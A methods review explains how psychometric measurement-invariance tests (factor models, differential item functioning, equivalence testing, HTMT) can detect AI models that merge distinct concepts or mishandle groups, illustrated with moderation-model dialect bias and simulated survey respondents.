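# Detecting when AI models conflate distinct concepts with measurement-invariance tests

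## What are invariance tests, and what does it mean for a model to conflate concepts?

A test or questionnaire has measurement invariance when people with the same level of whatever it measures tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental attributes, check for it statistically, mostly to learn whether they can fairly compare exam or personality scores across sexes, ethnic groups or countries. Researchers have begun to run similar checks on AI models, which can take tests, stand in for survey respondents or grade texts. These checks might also reveal conflation, where a model treats two distinct concepts or groups as interchangeable. There is no established method for this, and the evidence comes from studies that each test part of the approach.

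A hypothetical moderation model reads online comments and scores each one for how insulting and how threatening it is. Over thousands of comments, the two scores are almost identical. The model also gives higher hostility scores to comments in one dialect than to equally hostile comments in another.

The case is invented, but both halves have real counterparts. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2023) ran 1.15 million German-language tweets through Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, insulting and so on. (The service is due to end on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) They kept five of its scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, profanity, insult and identity attack. The correlations between these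 scores had a median of .85 and ranged from .56 to .96, and a factor analysis, which looks for the few dimensions behind many scores, put all five on one dimension. The researchers therefore averaged the five scores, which was reasonable for their purpose. But the correlations alone don't show whether the service confuses insults with identity attacks or whether people who tweet one usually tweet the other too.

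Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English (reviewed by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026, in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*). Here too, the raw gap is inconclusive, since the two sets of tweets may differ in how hostile they are. Two studies that use matched texts come closer to the invented case. For *Not Safe for All* (2026), researchers translated 4,616 image prompts from standard American English into five other dialects, keeping the meaning, and found that the text filters of image generators reacted to features of the dialect rather than to what the prompt depicted. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's drafts during training, on paired texts and found them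 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences when the text was in African American Language.

### The vocabulary and the two basic models

A construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as hatefulness or extraversion. An item is one question, prompt or rating criterion. The respondent is whatever supplies one row of the data, such as a pupil in a school exam or a comment in the moderation case. Its latent trait, written θ (theta), is its unobserved position on the construct, which the analyst estimates from the answers. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) treated comments as respondents in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They broke hate speech into ten rating items, had 11,143 crowd workers label 50,070 comments, and estimated θ for each comment on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. The analyst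 can divide respondents into groups by any feature of interest, such as a pupil's first language, a comment's dialect, or whether the respondent is a human or an AI model.

Two equations connect the trait to the answers. For answers on a graded scale, analysts mostly use the linear factor model:

x = ν + λθ + ε

Here x is the answer to one item. The intercept ν (nu) is the average answer from respondents whose trait θ is zero, which by convention usually means average respondents. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the answer rises for each unit of θ, and the error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the answer. Suppose the item is an insult score from 0 to 100, with an intercept of 40 and a loading of 15. A comment one unit above average in hostility then scores 55 plus the error. An item with a loading near zero provides almost no information about the trait, even if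 its wording seems sensible.

A straight line fits yes-or-no answers badly, because far enough along it predicts probabilities below 0 or above 1. The two-parameter item response model bends the line into an S:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability of a correct or positive answer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the trait level at which P is one half. For a moderation model that flags comments, b is how hostile a comment must be for the model to have a 50% chance of flagging it. The discrimination a sets how steep the S-shaped curve is. A respondent one unit above b has a 73% chance of a positive answer when a = 1 and an 88% chance when a = 2. If a is the same for every item, this is the one-parameter, or Rasch, model. Kennedy and colleagues used a version with an extra term for each human rater's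 severity, so that a harsh rater would not make a comment look worse than it was.

The difficulty parameter complicates the opening case. Kennedy and colleagues treat insults and threats as levels of a single construct, with insults under "hostility" and threats two steps higher under "violence". Anyone who accepts that scale should expect insult and threat items to follow the same θ, but not to have identical scores, because the items differ in difficulty. For example, if the insult item has a difficulty of 0 and the threat item a difficulty of 2, both with a = 1, a comment at θ = 1 has a 73% chance of being flagged as an insult and a 27% chance of being flagged as a threat. Near-identical scores would therefore be a fault on either theory, whereas scores that merely rise and fall together would be a fault only if insults and threats are separate constructs. Someone has to decide beforehand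 which theory is right, based on what the concepts mean, because the statistics cannot determine it.

### Invariance, DIF and impact

The usual definition of measurement invariance, which Meredith published in 1993, is a single line:

F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ)

F is the distribution of the answers, g is the group and the upright bar means "given". Under invariance, once the trait level is known, knowing the group doesn't help predict the answers. In the factor model, this requires the same intercept, loading and spread of errors in every group (analysts usually test these in stages). In the item response model, it requires the same a and b in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to language models in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, and argue that without invariance, a model's score on a human personality test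 cannot be interpreted the way a human's score would be.

Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a failure of invariance in a single item. Thissen's *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis* illustrates it with a spelling test of 1,000 college students. Among men and women of equal spelling ability, "shrapnel" was harder for the women and "velveteen" was harder for the men.

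DIF differs from impact, which is a real difference between groups in the trait itself. If men are taller than women on average, the gap that an accurate tape measure finds is impact. A tape measure that adds two centimetres whenever it measures a woman has DIF. Comparing group averages doesn't separate the two. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all of them predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in Standard American English. That difference in rates could be impact, DIF or both. To separate them, an analyst has to compare tweets at the same θ, which is never observed. The analyst therefore chooses anchor items, assumes they are invariant, uses them to put both groups on one scale, and tests the remaining items against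 that scale.

Under the definition, the trait is held constant, but the wording may vary. As Sabadin and colleagues point out, a word that is a slur in one community can express solidarity in another, so the same sentence may be more or less hostile depending on who says it to whom. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. A model that used dialect to interpret a comment's meaning could satisfy invariance while giving different scores to the same words.

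### Three kinds of conflation

The insult and threat scores in the moderation case are an example of merged concepts, meaning that a model's answers about two constructs follow a single latent trait. A high correlation isn't enough to show this, because distinct constructs often occur together. Many threats, for example, also contain insults.

In the dialect half of the case, the model uses group membership as a cue. Its answer changes with the group even when the trait level is the same, which violates the invariance equation. DIF analysis tests for this violation.

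A model can also make the opposite error and merge groups, answering identically for two groups known to differ. Suppose a pollster asks a language model to answer a survey question about fuel taxes first as a series of farmers and then as a series of city dwellers, and gets the same spread of answers both times, although surveys of real farmers and city dwellers show a wide gap. Invariance tests would not detect this error, because they look for group differences that remain at equal trait levels, and a model that gives every group the same answers has none. The answers lack impact, which an analyst can notice only with outside data on how the real groups differ. A developer who trains a model to ignore group membership altogether might stop it from using group as a cue but cause it to merge groups instead.

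### Who counts as the respondent

Each of these definitions refers to respondents, but it isn't obvious what counts as a respondent when the test is given to AI models. Sühr and colleagues note that some researchers treat a model as an individual, others as a population with a distribution of answers, and others as a source of personas, and they want researchers to justify this choice rather than make it ad hoc. Researchers use three designs.

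In a panel, each row is one model. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. The models are the respondents, the questions are the items, and the recorded response is whether the model answered correctly. Panels can also use questionnaires. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave tests of personality and risk preference to 56 language models and to large human samples, and *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models and 45 questionnaires. A panel can show whether models that score high on one construct also score high on another. It measures differences between models, and the models may be less independent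 than they look. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, many of them built on a very few pre-trained ones.

In a persona study, a single model answers questions as many different people. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used 272 people's answers to seven psychological questionnaires. The researchers put one person's answers to one questionnaire into the prompt and asked the model to fill in the other six as that person, then repeated this with each questionnaire in turn. This let them compare the correlations between the model's answers on 16 subscales with those of the real people. The model's correlations show which traits its answers link together in people, but not whether the model itself has any of those traits.

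The moderation case uses the remaining design, in which one model rates many texts and each text is a row. The analyst can test whether the model's scores distinguish between the criteria, and whether they measure those criteria the same way across kinds of text.

These designs can give opposite answers about the same models. Suppose fifty moderation models each rank comments in almost the same order for insult as for threat. The models also differ in overall strictness, and a model's strictness about insults is unrelated to its strictness about threats. An analyst who gives each model one row of average scores will find two separate traits. If the analyst instead gives each comment a row and analyzes each model separately, every model will show a single trait. Both results are correct, but only the second is evidence about whether concepts are merged inside a model.

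### Where the tests came from

DIF analysis grew out of American educational testing. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers looked for mathematical ways to determine whether a test discriminated, as Hutchinson and Mitchell recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019). Anne Cleary called a whole test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for a subgroup, and found little sign of this when comparing SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools. In 1968 Cleary and Hilton examined individual items, and in 1973 Angoff and Ford plotted the difficulty of SAT items for Black students against their difficulty for White students to find outliers. Lord objected in 1977 that the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of difficulty and used the item response parameter b instead. By that method, according to Thissen, 38 of 85 SAT items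 worked differently in the two groups. Scheuneman's 1979 definition is close to the modern one: people of the same ability should have the same probability of a correct answer, whatever their group.

Research on factorial invariance is older and was not originally about fairness. In 1935 Thurstone wanted the weight of an ability in a test to stay the same when the test was moved to a different battery, as a sign that factor analysis had found something real, but thought invariance across populations was too much to expect. Jöreskog made factorial invariance testable in 1971 with a method for fitting the factor model to several groups at once, and Meredith's 1993 paper brought both traditions under the name of measurement invariance. In 2019 Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to DIF in research on the fairness of machine learning models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across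 Languages?* (2026) reported DIF between English and other languages for an average of 48.3% of the tested items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. An item has DIF in that comparison if it became unusually hard or easy for models in the other language, which a clumsy translation could cause just as easily as a gap in the models' abilities.

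## What would conflation look like in a model's answers?

The linear factor model predicts a different statistical pattern for each kind of conflation. Merged concepts affect how strongly a model's answers correlate, while errors about groups affect the difference between two groups' average answers. Each pattern can also arise without conflation, so an analyst needs controls to rule out other causes.

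### When two concepts follow one trait

Suppose a moderation model scores comments on several insult items and several threat items. If its answers keep the concepts apart, the insult items load on one latent trait and the threat items on another. The correlation between the two traits is the factor correlation, written φ (phi). For standardized scores, the correlation r between an insult item and a threat item should then be

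r = λ₁ × φ × λ₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the loadings of the two items. If the model merges the concepts, φ is 1 and r is just the product of the loadings. Two items with loadings of 0.8 would then correlate at only 0.64, because measurement error hides part of the overlap. If the loadings were 0.95, the same correlation of 0.64 would imply a φ of about 0.71, which leaves a good deal of room between the concepts. The raw correlation can't distinguish these cases.

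*An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) says that two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs. In the organizational research that Rönkkö and Cho reviewed, the most common check was to compare a model with separate factors to one that merges them. If one factor fits as well as two, the answers give no reason to add a second trait. Some researchers instead fixed φ, the correlation between the factors, at 1 and checked whether the fit got worse. Rönkkö and Cho found no study that treated discriminant validity as a matter of degree, although a φ of 0.9 falls between complete merger and clean separation.

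A high φ may reflect the comments themselves, for example if most threats in the sample also contain insults. A reference correlation controls for this, such as the φ from careful human raters who scored the same comments. If the raters' φ is 0.6 and the model's is 0.98, the comments can't explain the gap. Persona studies can use real people's answers as the reference. The review in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that Shi and Haupt found that simulated philosophers' answers correlate too strongly across questions.

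Response bias can also push φ up, but only if it varies from row to row. If some models in a panel tend to give high numbers and others low ones, whatever the item, then all items worded in the same direction will correlate, even those about unrelated constructs. This is a current problem with personality questionnaires. Items worded in the opposite direction help expose the bias, as does a second way of asking. Campbell and Fiske, who coined the term "discriminant validity" in 1959, wanted measurements of one trait by two methods to agree more closely than measurements of two traits by one method.

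The items may also inflate φ. A question about whether a comment would "frighten or humiliate" its target measures both constructs. If the analyst's factor model lets that item load on only one of them, the remaining overlap raises the estimate of φ.

### When the group changes the answer

For groups, the relevant prediction concerns averages. If an item has the same loading in both groups, their average answers differ by

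gap = (ν₂ − ν₁) + λ(μ₂ − μ₁)

where μ is a group's average on the trait. The difference in intercepts, ν₂ − ν₁, is DIF, and the part that comes from the difference in trait averages is impact. A model that uses the group as a cue produces a difference in intercepts. In the item response model, the same error shows up as a shift in difficulty. Suppose a moderation model's flagging item has a difficulty of 0 for comments in standard English and −1 for comments in a dialect, with a = 1 in both. A comment at θ = 0 then has a 50% chance of a flag in standard English and a 73% chance in the dialect.

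This reasoning requires the two comments to be equally hostile, but the analyst can only estimate their hostility. Suppose the estimate is fair but noisy, with a reliability of 0.8 within each group, meaning that 80% of the variation in the estimates is real. The best guess at a comment's true hostility is then a fifth of the way from its estimate to its group's average. If the group averages are one standard deviation apart, comments from different groups with identical estimates will differ in true hostility by 0.2 standard deviations on average, and a fair item will seem to have DIF.

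The analyst may also match on the wrong thing. *Different Kinds of DIF* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) gives the hypothetical example of a psychologist who measures height by questionnaire and includes the item "I would do well on a basketball team." Women agree more often than men of the same height, because people compare themselves with their own sex. The item has DIF if the psychologist matches people on height in feet, but not if they are matched on height relative to their sex. Borsboom and colleagues argue that removing the item would be a mistake. Similarly, a model that grades school essays might judge a ten-year-old's essay against those of other ten-year-olds. Its grades would have DIF by age if the analyst matched essays on absolute quality, but whether that is a fault depends on whether the teacher wanted absolute grades or grades relative to age.

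### When a model passes because it can't tell groups apart

When a model merges two groups, both the intercepts and the trait averages in the equation for the gap are equal across the groups. An invariance test checks whether the intercepts are equal but not whether the trait averages are. Such a model passes more easily than people do, because if its answers have the same distribution in both groups, the analyst can force every loading and intercept to be equal without worsening the fit. Human data seldom fit that well. *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables* (Jiang, Mai and Yuan, 2017) cites a review which found that equal intercepts rarely hold in practice. A pollster who finds perfect invariance across twenty simulated nationalities should therefore suspect that the model is conflating them.

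For surveys, the outside evidence that exposes the error, a reference difference, can come from real respondents. For factual or legal questions, there is a ground truth. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses both facts and stated value judgements to build eight sets of 2,000 questions. One question asks which religious groups a synagogue could restrict its search to when hiring an executive director. Half of the questions in each set call for telling groups apart and half for treating them alike, so a model can't do well by always doing one or the other. The paper also reviews 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and classifies 32 as resting on the idea that groups should get the same treatment, so a model that ignored group membership entirely would do well on those 32.

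*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, uses a similar contrast. The human data support an effect of a person's role but not of gender. A model that shows neither effect has merged groups, and a model that shows both has used gender as a cue.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Once there is a reference difference, the analyst has to show that the model's own difference is close to zero. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it only tests whether the data contradict the hypothesis that the difference is exactly zero, and a small sample hardly ever will. Jiang and colleagues describe the same flaw in the usual tests of invariance. The test statistic is roughly the misfit multiplied by the sample size, so with few respondents even a serious misfit passes. Counsell, Cribbie and Flora (2020), in *Evaluating Equivalence Testing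 Methods for Measurement Invariance*, note that researchers often conclude that a measure is invariant from such a non-significant result. With an AI model, the opposite problem is as likely, because the analyst can easily collect a million answers, and at that size a trivial difference becomes significant.

Equivalence testing reverses the null hypothesis. The starting assumption is now that the difference is at least as large as some margin, and the data have to overturn it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, which consists of two one-sided tests. One tries to rule out differences at or below the lower margin, and the other tries to rule out differences at or above the upper margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the analyst can treat the difference as practically zero. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside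 the margins. (It is 90% because each test uses up 5% at one end.)

Suppose two groups of people differ by 0.5 standard deviations on a survey scale. The analyst counts a model as merging the groups if the difference in its answers is less than half as large, so the margin is ±0.25. In one study the model's difference is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.10. The 90% confidence interval is 0.05 ± 1.645 × 0.10, or −0.11 to 0.21. This interval lies inside the margin, so the result supports equivalence, and the model has failed to reproduce a difference that exists among people.

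In another study the model's difference is again 0.05, but the standard error is 0.30, so the interval runs from −0.44 to 0.54. It includes both zero and the full human difference of 0.5, so the result doesn't show whether the model merges the groups. An ordinary significance test would have called both studies' results non-significant, even though only the first is good evidence of merged groups.

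If the answers are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, a standard error of 0.10 requires about 200 answers per group, and one of 0.30 requires about 22. The formula in Lakens gives about 275 per group for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence at this margin when the true difference is zero. But repeated answers from a model may not be equivalent to answers from separate respondents. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against treating dependent outputs as independent, because doing so makes results look more certain than they are. A thousand answers to one prompt give a precise average for that prompt, but they don't show how the model would answer the same question if it were worded differently.

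Simulated samples tend to vary less than human ones, as the review in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* notes, so the analyst should divide both the human and the model's group differences by the human standard deviation. Suppose two groups of people differ by 0.5 points on a scale where people have a standard deviation of 1, while the model's groups differ by 0.2 points and its answers have a standard deviation of 0.4. Dividing the model's difference by its own standard deviation gives 0.5, which seems to match the human result. Dividing it by the human standard deviation gives 0.2, less than half the human result.

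Any margin is partly a judgement. Lakens recommends the smallest difference that would matter in theory or practice or, failing that, the smallest one the study has the power to detect. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of models as annotators, bases its margin on how much human annotators ordinarily vary. The example's margin, half the human difference, is easy to explain, but the human difference is also an estimate, and the margin should allow for any uncertainty in it.

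*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) uses a second equivalence test, which checks whether the model's effect is close to the human effect. A model can fail this test without conflating the concepts, for example by exaggerating or reversing the human difference. The suggested margin is typically 0.05 for standardized effects, a fifth of the margin in the example. The test would therefore need at least 25 times as many answers, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the margin.

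### Why a difference might be missing

Even with plenty of data, a model can show an average difference near zero between two groups that it does distinguish. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, asked three language models to fill in a short loneliness scale as younger or older adults in four European countries, and compared the results with a survey of real people. In Sweden, surveyed people aged 65 or over scored 1.30 points lower than those aged 18 to 34, on a scale from 3 to 9. The gap for Mistral Small 4 was 0.03, but that figure averages three wordings of the prompt, and the gaps for the individual wordings have opposite signs. The model did distinguish the age groups, but not in a consistent direction. In France, Italy and Poland, it made older people lonelier under every wording, which reverses the survey's finding and is a serious error,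 but a different one from merging the groups.

A model may also have information about a difference that its simulated answers don't show. When GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, answered as individual French adults, the age gap in loneliness was −0.23, compared with −1.00 among real people. When Li and colleagues asked it to estimate the distribution of scores in each age group, the gap was −0.95. An analyst who saw only the simulated answers might have concluded that the model didn't associate age with loneliness correctly.

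Fairness training or instructions could have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that prompts telling models to be unbiased nearly always made them worse at recognizing legitimate differences. Given such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that models can often tell groups apart but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They had ten models first decide whether a question called for equal or different treatment, and then answer it. This method produced the best score for recognizing differences in 28 of 40 model-dataset combinations.

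The result fits their explanation but supports it less strongly than it seems to. In the preliminary step, Llama-3-8B classified at least 98.9% of the questions in every dataset as calling for different treatment, but only half did. On two of the four datasets, giving the models the wrong decision instead of the right one had little effect on their final answers. The extra step may therefore work partly by making models more likely to pick a group. They still had to pick the correct group to get credit, which they couldn't do reliably without some knowledge of the difference.

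Finally, raters may notice a difference that the answer format gives them no way to record. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) had ten professional translators score Korean translations of English documents. Some translations came from a single system, and others were patchworks of sentences or paragraphs from several systems. On a 100-point scale, the single-system translations scored one point lower on average, with a 90% interval of −2.05 to 0.04. That interval is inside the study's margin of ±3, so by the logic of the worked example the two kinds of translation received equivalent scores. But when three raters compared matched passages side by side and had to choose which read like the work of one translator, they chose the single-system passage 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scoring procedure is at fault,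 because raters score each segment and cannot record a judgement of the whole document.

That side-by-side comparison is a positive control, a check that the difference is detectable. The same check works on an AI model. If a model gives identical answers on fuel taxes when simulating farmers and city dwellers, the analyst can ask it directly which group is more opposed. A correct reply would show that the model has the information but the simulation fails to use it. The simulated survey would still be useless to the pollster, but the remedy would be different than if the model lacked the information.

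### Changing one concept at a time

Most of the rival explanations for merged concepts arise because the analyst takes the material as it comes. Suppose a model's insult score depends on how insulting a comment really is (I) and how threatening it really is (T):

insult score = αI + βT

A model that keeps the concepts apart has β = 0. But if I and T correlate at 0.9 in the comments, even perfect scores for both will correlate at 0.9. With good outside measurements of I and T, regression could estimate β from the same comments, though not very precisely, because this correlation makes the variance of the estimate about five times what it would be if I and T were uncorrelated.

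The researcher can avoid this by adding a threat to a comment without changing its insulting content. This holds I constant, so any change in the insult score must come from β. Suppose the threat score rises by an average of 40 points over 200 such pairs. If the insult score rises by 38, the model is treating threats as insults, but if it rises by only 3, the model keeps them apart, however closely the scores correlated in the original comments. The researcher should also add insults and measure the change in the threat score, because the model may confuse the two in only one direction. Claiming that a score did not change requires an equivalence test here too.

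The method also applies to groups. To test whether a model uses dialect as a cue, a researcher can rewrite a comment in another dialect without changing its meaning, as the translated prompts in *Not Safe for All* were meant to do. To test whether the model merges groups, the researcher changes only the group named in the prompt. For example, Li and colleagues used prompts for younger and older adults that were identical except for the age.

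The weakness of this method is that the edit may change more than the researcher intended. Adding a threat to a comment makes it longer and may also make it more insulting. Language models can also react to changes that should be irrelevant. Lin cites a study in which replacing the label "Case 1" with "(A)" considerably shifted models' moral judgements. He advises researchers to manipulate the theoretical variable rather than the wording, and to check that the manipulation worked. In the moderation example, human raters could confirm that only the threat level had changed, and paraphrases that alter neither concept would show how much the scores change with wording alone. Researchers have run experiments like this on models that act as judges.

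Another objection is that the edited texts may be unlike anything the model processes in use. Courteous threats, for example, are rare. If a model confuses threats with insults only in texts that contain one without the other, and such texts almost never occur, the confusion may have little practical effect. The correlation between threats and insults in ordinary comments is therefore better evidence of how often a mistake will matter, although controlled edits are better evidence of what the score responds to.

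| Kind of conflation | Sign | Test | Rival explanations | Needed controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged concepts | φ near 1, or one factor fits as well as two | Compare one-factor and two-factor models, and estimate φ with an interval | The constructs go together in the material; response bias; items that measure both constructs | Human φ for the same material; items worded in the opposite direction or a second answer format; edits that change one concept |
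| Group used as a cue | DIF: different answers at the same trait level | DIF analysis with anchor items | A noisy or badly chosen matching variable | A more reliable match; a repeat with another matching variable; paired texts that differ only in group |
| Merged groups | No difference where a reference shows one | Equivalence test on the model's difference | Low power; opposite effects that cancel out; a default to equal treatment; an answer format with no room for the difference | Enough independent answers; separate results for each prompt wording; a direct question as a positive control |

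## How does a factor model test whether two concepts are kept apart?

A factor model estimates φ, the correlation between two latent traits, and lets an analyst test whether the true value could be 1. This requires only one sample, such as the comments scored by a single moderation model. With two samples, such as answers from people and from language models, the analyst can also test whether the items measure the same traits in both.

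### Testing φ in one sample

In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides in advance which items belong to which trait, and software finds the loadings and the φ that best reproduce the correlations between the items. Suppose a moderation model scores 1,000 comments on three insult items and three threat items. The analyst fits a two-factor model twice, first leaving φ free and then fixing it at 1. The chi-square statistic, χ², measures how poorly a factor model fits the data, and it can't fall when the analyst fixes φ. If it rises by more than 3.84, the analyst can reject a complete merger at the 5% level.

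The test requires both traits to have a variance of 1, because otherwise the software fixes their covariance rather than their correlation. Rönkkö and Cho found signs that this mistake is fairly common. The test is also too narrow, because with enough comments it will reject a merger even when φ is 0.98, and traits that correlate that strongly are hard to regard as separate concepts.

Rönkkö and Cho therefore recommend checking the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for φ. If it is below 0.8, they see no evidence of a problem. They call the problem marginal if the limit is between 0.8 and 0.9, moderate between 0.9 and 1, and severe at 1 or above. They based these bands on how researchers have judged such correlations in practice, because they don't think simulations can yield an ideal cut-off.

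A high upper limit may only mean that the sample is small. In simulations by Rönkkö and Cho with loadings of 0.8 and a true φ of 0.9, 29% of the intervals included 1 when there were 50 respondents, compared with 0.5% when there were 250. A panel of 50 language models is therefore small for this purpose. The lower limit also matters for a claim that a model merges two concepts. An interval from 0.93 to 0.99 would support the claim, but one from 0.55 to 1.02 would be compatible with anything from a moderate correlation to a perfect one.

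In the same simulations, the estimate of φ rose when some items measured both constructs. When the true φ was 0.7 and one in three of the second trait's items also depended on the first trait, the average estimate was 0.82. When two in three did, it was 0.89. Adding the extra loadings to the factor model brought the average back to about 0.70.

Even an accurate φ doesn't by itself show whether two concepts are distinct. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population and still be distinct. They also describe two thermometers that both measure temperature, one only above freezing and the other only below. Each shows zero outside its range, so their readings correlate at only about 0.45. The same could happen with insult and threat scores if, as Kennedy and colleagues assume, insults and threats are different levels of a single scale.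 The insult score might reach its maximum before the threat score rises above zero. A moderate φ would then be no evidence that the model has two concepts.

### Correcting for unreliability

Sometimes the analyst has only a total score for each construct and can't fit a factor model to the items. The analyst can still estimate φ by dividing the observed correlation r by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

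φ ≈ r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose the insult and threat totals correlate at 0.72, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.72/√(0.80 × 0.75), or about 0.93. The two concepts therefore overlap almost completely, much more than the raw correlation suggests.

The result depends heavily on the reliabilities. If both were 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.76. If the observed correlation were 0.80 and the reliabilities stayed at 0.80 and 0.75, the formula would give 1.03. A correlation can't exceed 1, so such a result usually means that sampling error has affected one of the figures or that a reliability estimate is too low.

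Choosing a reliability estimate is harder with language models because they can repeat an answer exactly. An analyst who runs the same prompts twice may find a reliability near 1, and the correction then changes almost nothing. Cronbach's alpha, the more common estimate, uses the correlations between different items on the same scale, so it counts whatever is peculiar to one item's wording as error. Alpha is closer to what the analyst needs if the question is whether two concepts overlap regardless of wording.

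### HTMT and the Fornell–Larcker criterion

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, estimates φ directly from the correlations between items:

HTMT = average correlation between the two sets of items / √(average within set 1 × average within set 2)

Suppose insult items correlate with threat items at 0.50 on average, insult items with one another at 0.64, and threat items with one another at 0.49. The geometric mean of the last two figures is 0.56, so the ratio is 0.50/0.56, or 0.89. That is above the usual threshold of 0.85 but below the more lenient one of 0.90.

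Rönkkö and Cho prove that HTMT is equivalent to the correction for unreliability when the reliability formula assumes all items are equally good. When they gave the items unequal loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a true φ of 0.8 produced an average HTMT of 0.88. HTMT would then usually exceed the 0.85 threshold and indicate a problem, even though the factor model's estimate averaged 0.80. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021), in *HTMT2*, modified the ratio to relax the assumption of equally good items. Franke and Sarstedt (2019), in *Heuristics versus statistics in discriminant validity*, view the original HTMT more favourably. In their simulations it performed about as well as the test that constrains φ, although they also identified situations in which both fail.

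The older Fornell–Larcker criterion compares φ² with the average variance extracted, which for standardized items is the mean of the squared loadings. Two traits pass if this average exceeds φ² for both of them. Rönkkö and Cho show that this is a poor test because its result depends on the quality of the items as well as the overlap between the traits. With loadings of 0.72, the average is 0.52, so a φ of 0.75 fails (φ² = 0.56). With loadings of 0.92, the average is 0.85, so a φ of 0.91 passes (φ² = 0.83). The criterion therefore rejects the pair of traits that is easier to tell apart. Many researchers also compare the average with the square of the uncorrected correlation, which makes the criterion easier to pass.

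### Counting factors with parallel analysis

Parallel analysis estimates how many factors are needed to explain the answers, without requiring the analyst to say which items belong together. Software computes the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how many items' worth of variance each dimension accounts for. It then generates many random datasets of the same size, in which the items are unrelated, and computes their eigenvalues. The analyst keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue exceeds a threshold set by the corresponding eigenvalues from the random datasets, usually their average or 95th percentile.

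Parallel analysis can miss a real distinction when there are few items. For six items with loadings of 0.8, three per trait, and a φ of 0.7, the first two eigenvalues are 3.62 and 0.94. In random data, the second largest of six eigenvalues is typically a little above 1, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor. Yet most researchers would accept two traits with a φ of 0.7 as distinct. With ten items per trait, the second eigenvalue would be 2.28, and parallel analysis would keep both factors. An analyst who gets one factor from a short questionnaire should therefore check φ before concluding that a model merges the concepts.

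### Four levels of invariance between groups

Comparing two groups requires a factor model for each. The equation for an item is the same as before, except that each quantity now has a subscript for the group g:

x = ν_g + λ_g θ + ε_g

The analyst makes the two factor models equal in stages and checks at each stage whether they still fit. *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing* (Cole and Lacey, 2023) describes four levels of invariance, each adding constraints to the one before.

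| Level | Constraint added for every item | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same loadings are zero in both groups | Which items go with which trait |
| Metric | λ₁ = λ₂ | How much a trait varies, and how strongly it relates to other traits |
| Scalar | ν₁ = ν₂, or equal thresholds for ordered answers | Average trait levels |
| Residual (strict) | Var(ε₁) = Var(ε₂) | The spread and correlations of raw scores |

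Configural invariance requires both groups to have the same number of traits, with the same items measuring each trait, but the model's estimated values can differ between groups. A trait has no natural unit or zero point, so the software sets its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 separately in each group. A trait level of 1 in one group therefore can't yet be compared with a trait level of 1 in the other.

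Metric invariance means that the loadings are equal across groups, which gives the groups a common unit and lets the software estimate the second group's trait variance instead of setting it to 1. Cole and Lacey illustrate a failure of metric invariance with a questionnaire on responsive parenting that asks how often parents drive their children to school. In a city, responsive parents may walk or take the bus with their children, so the item has a lower loading there than in the suburbs.

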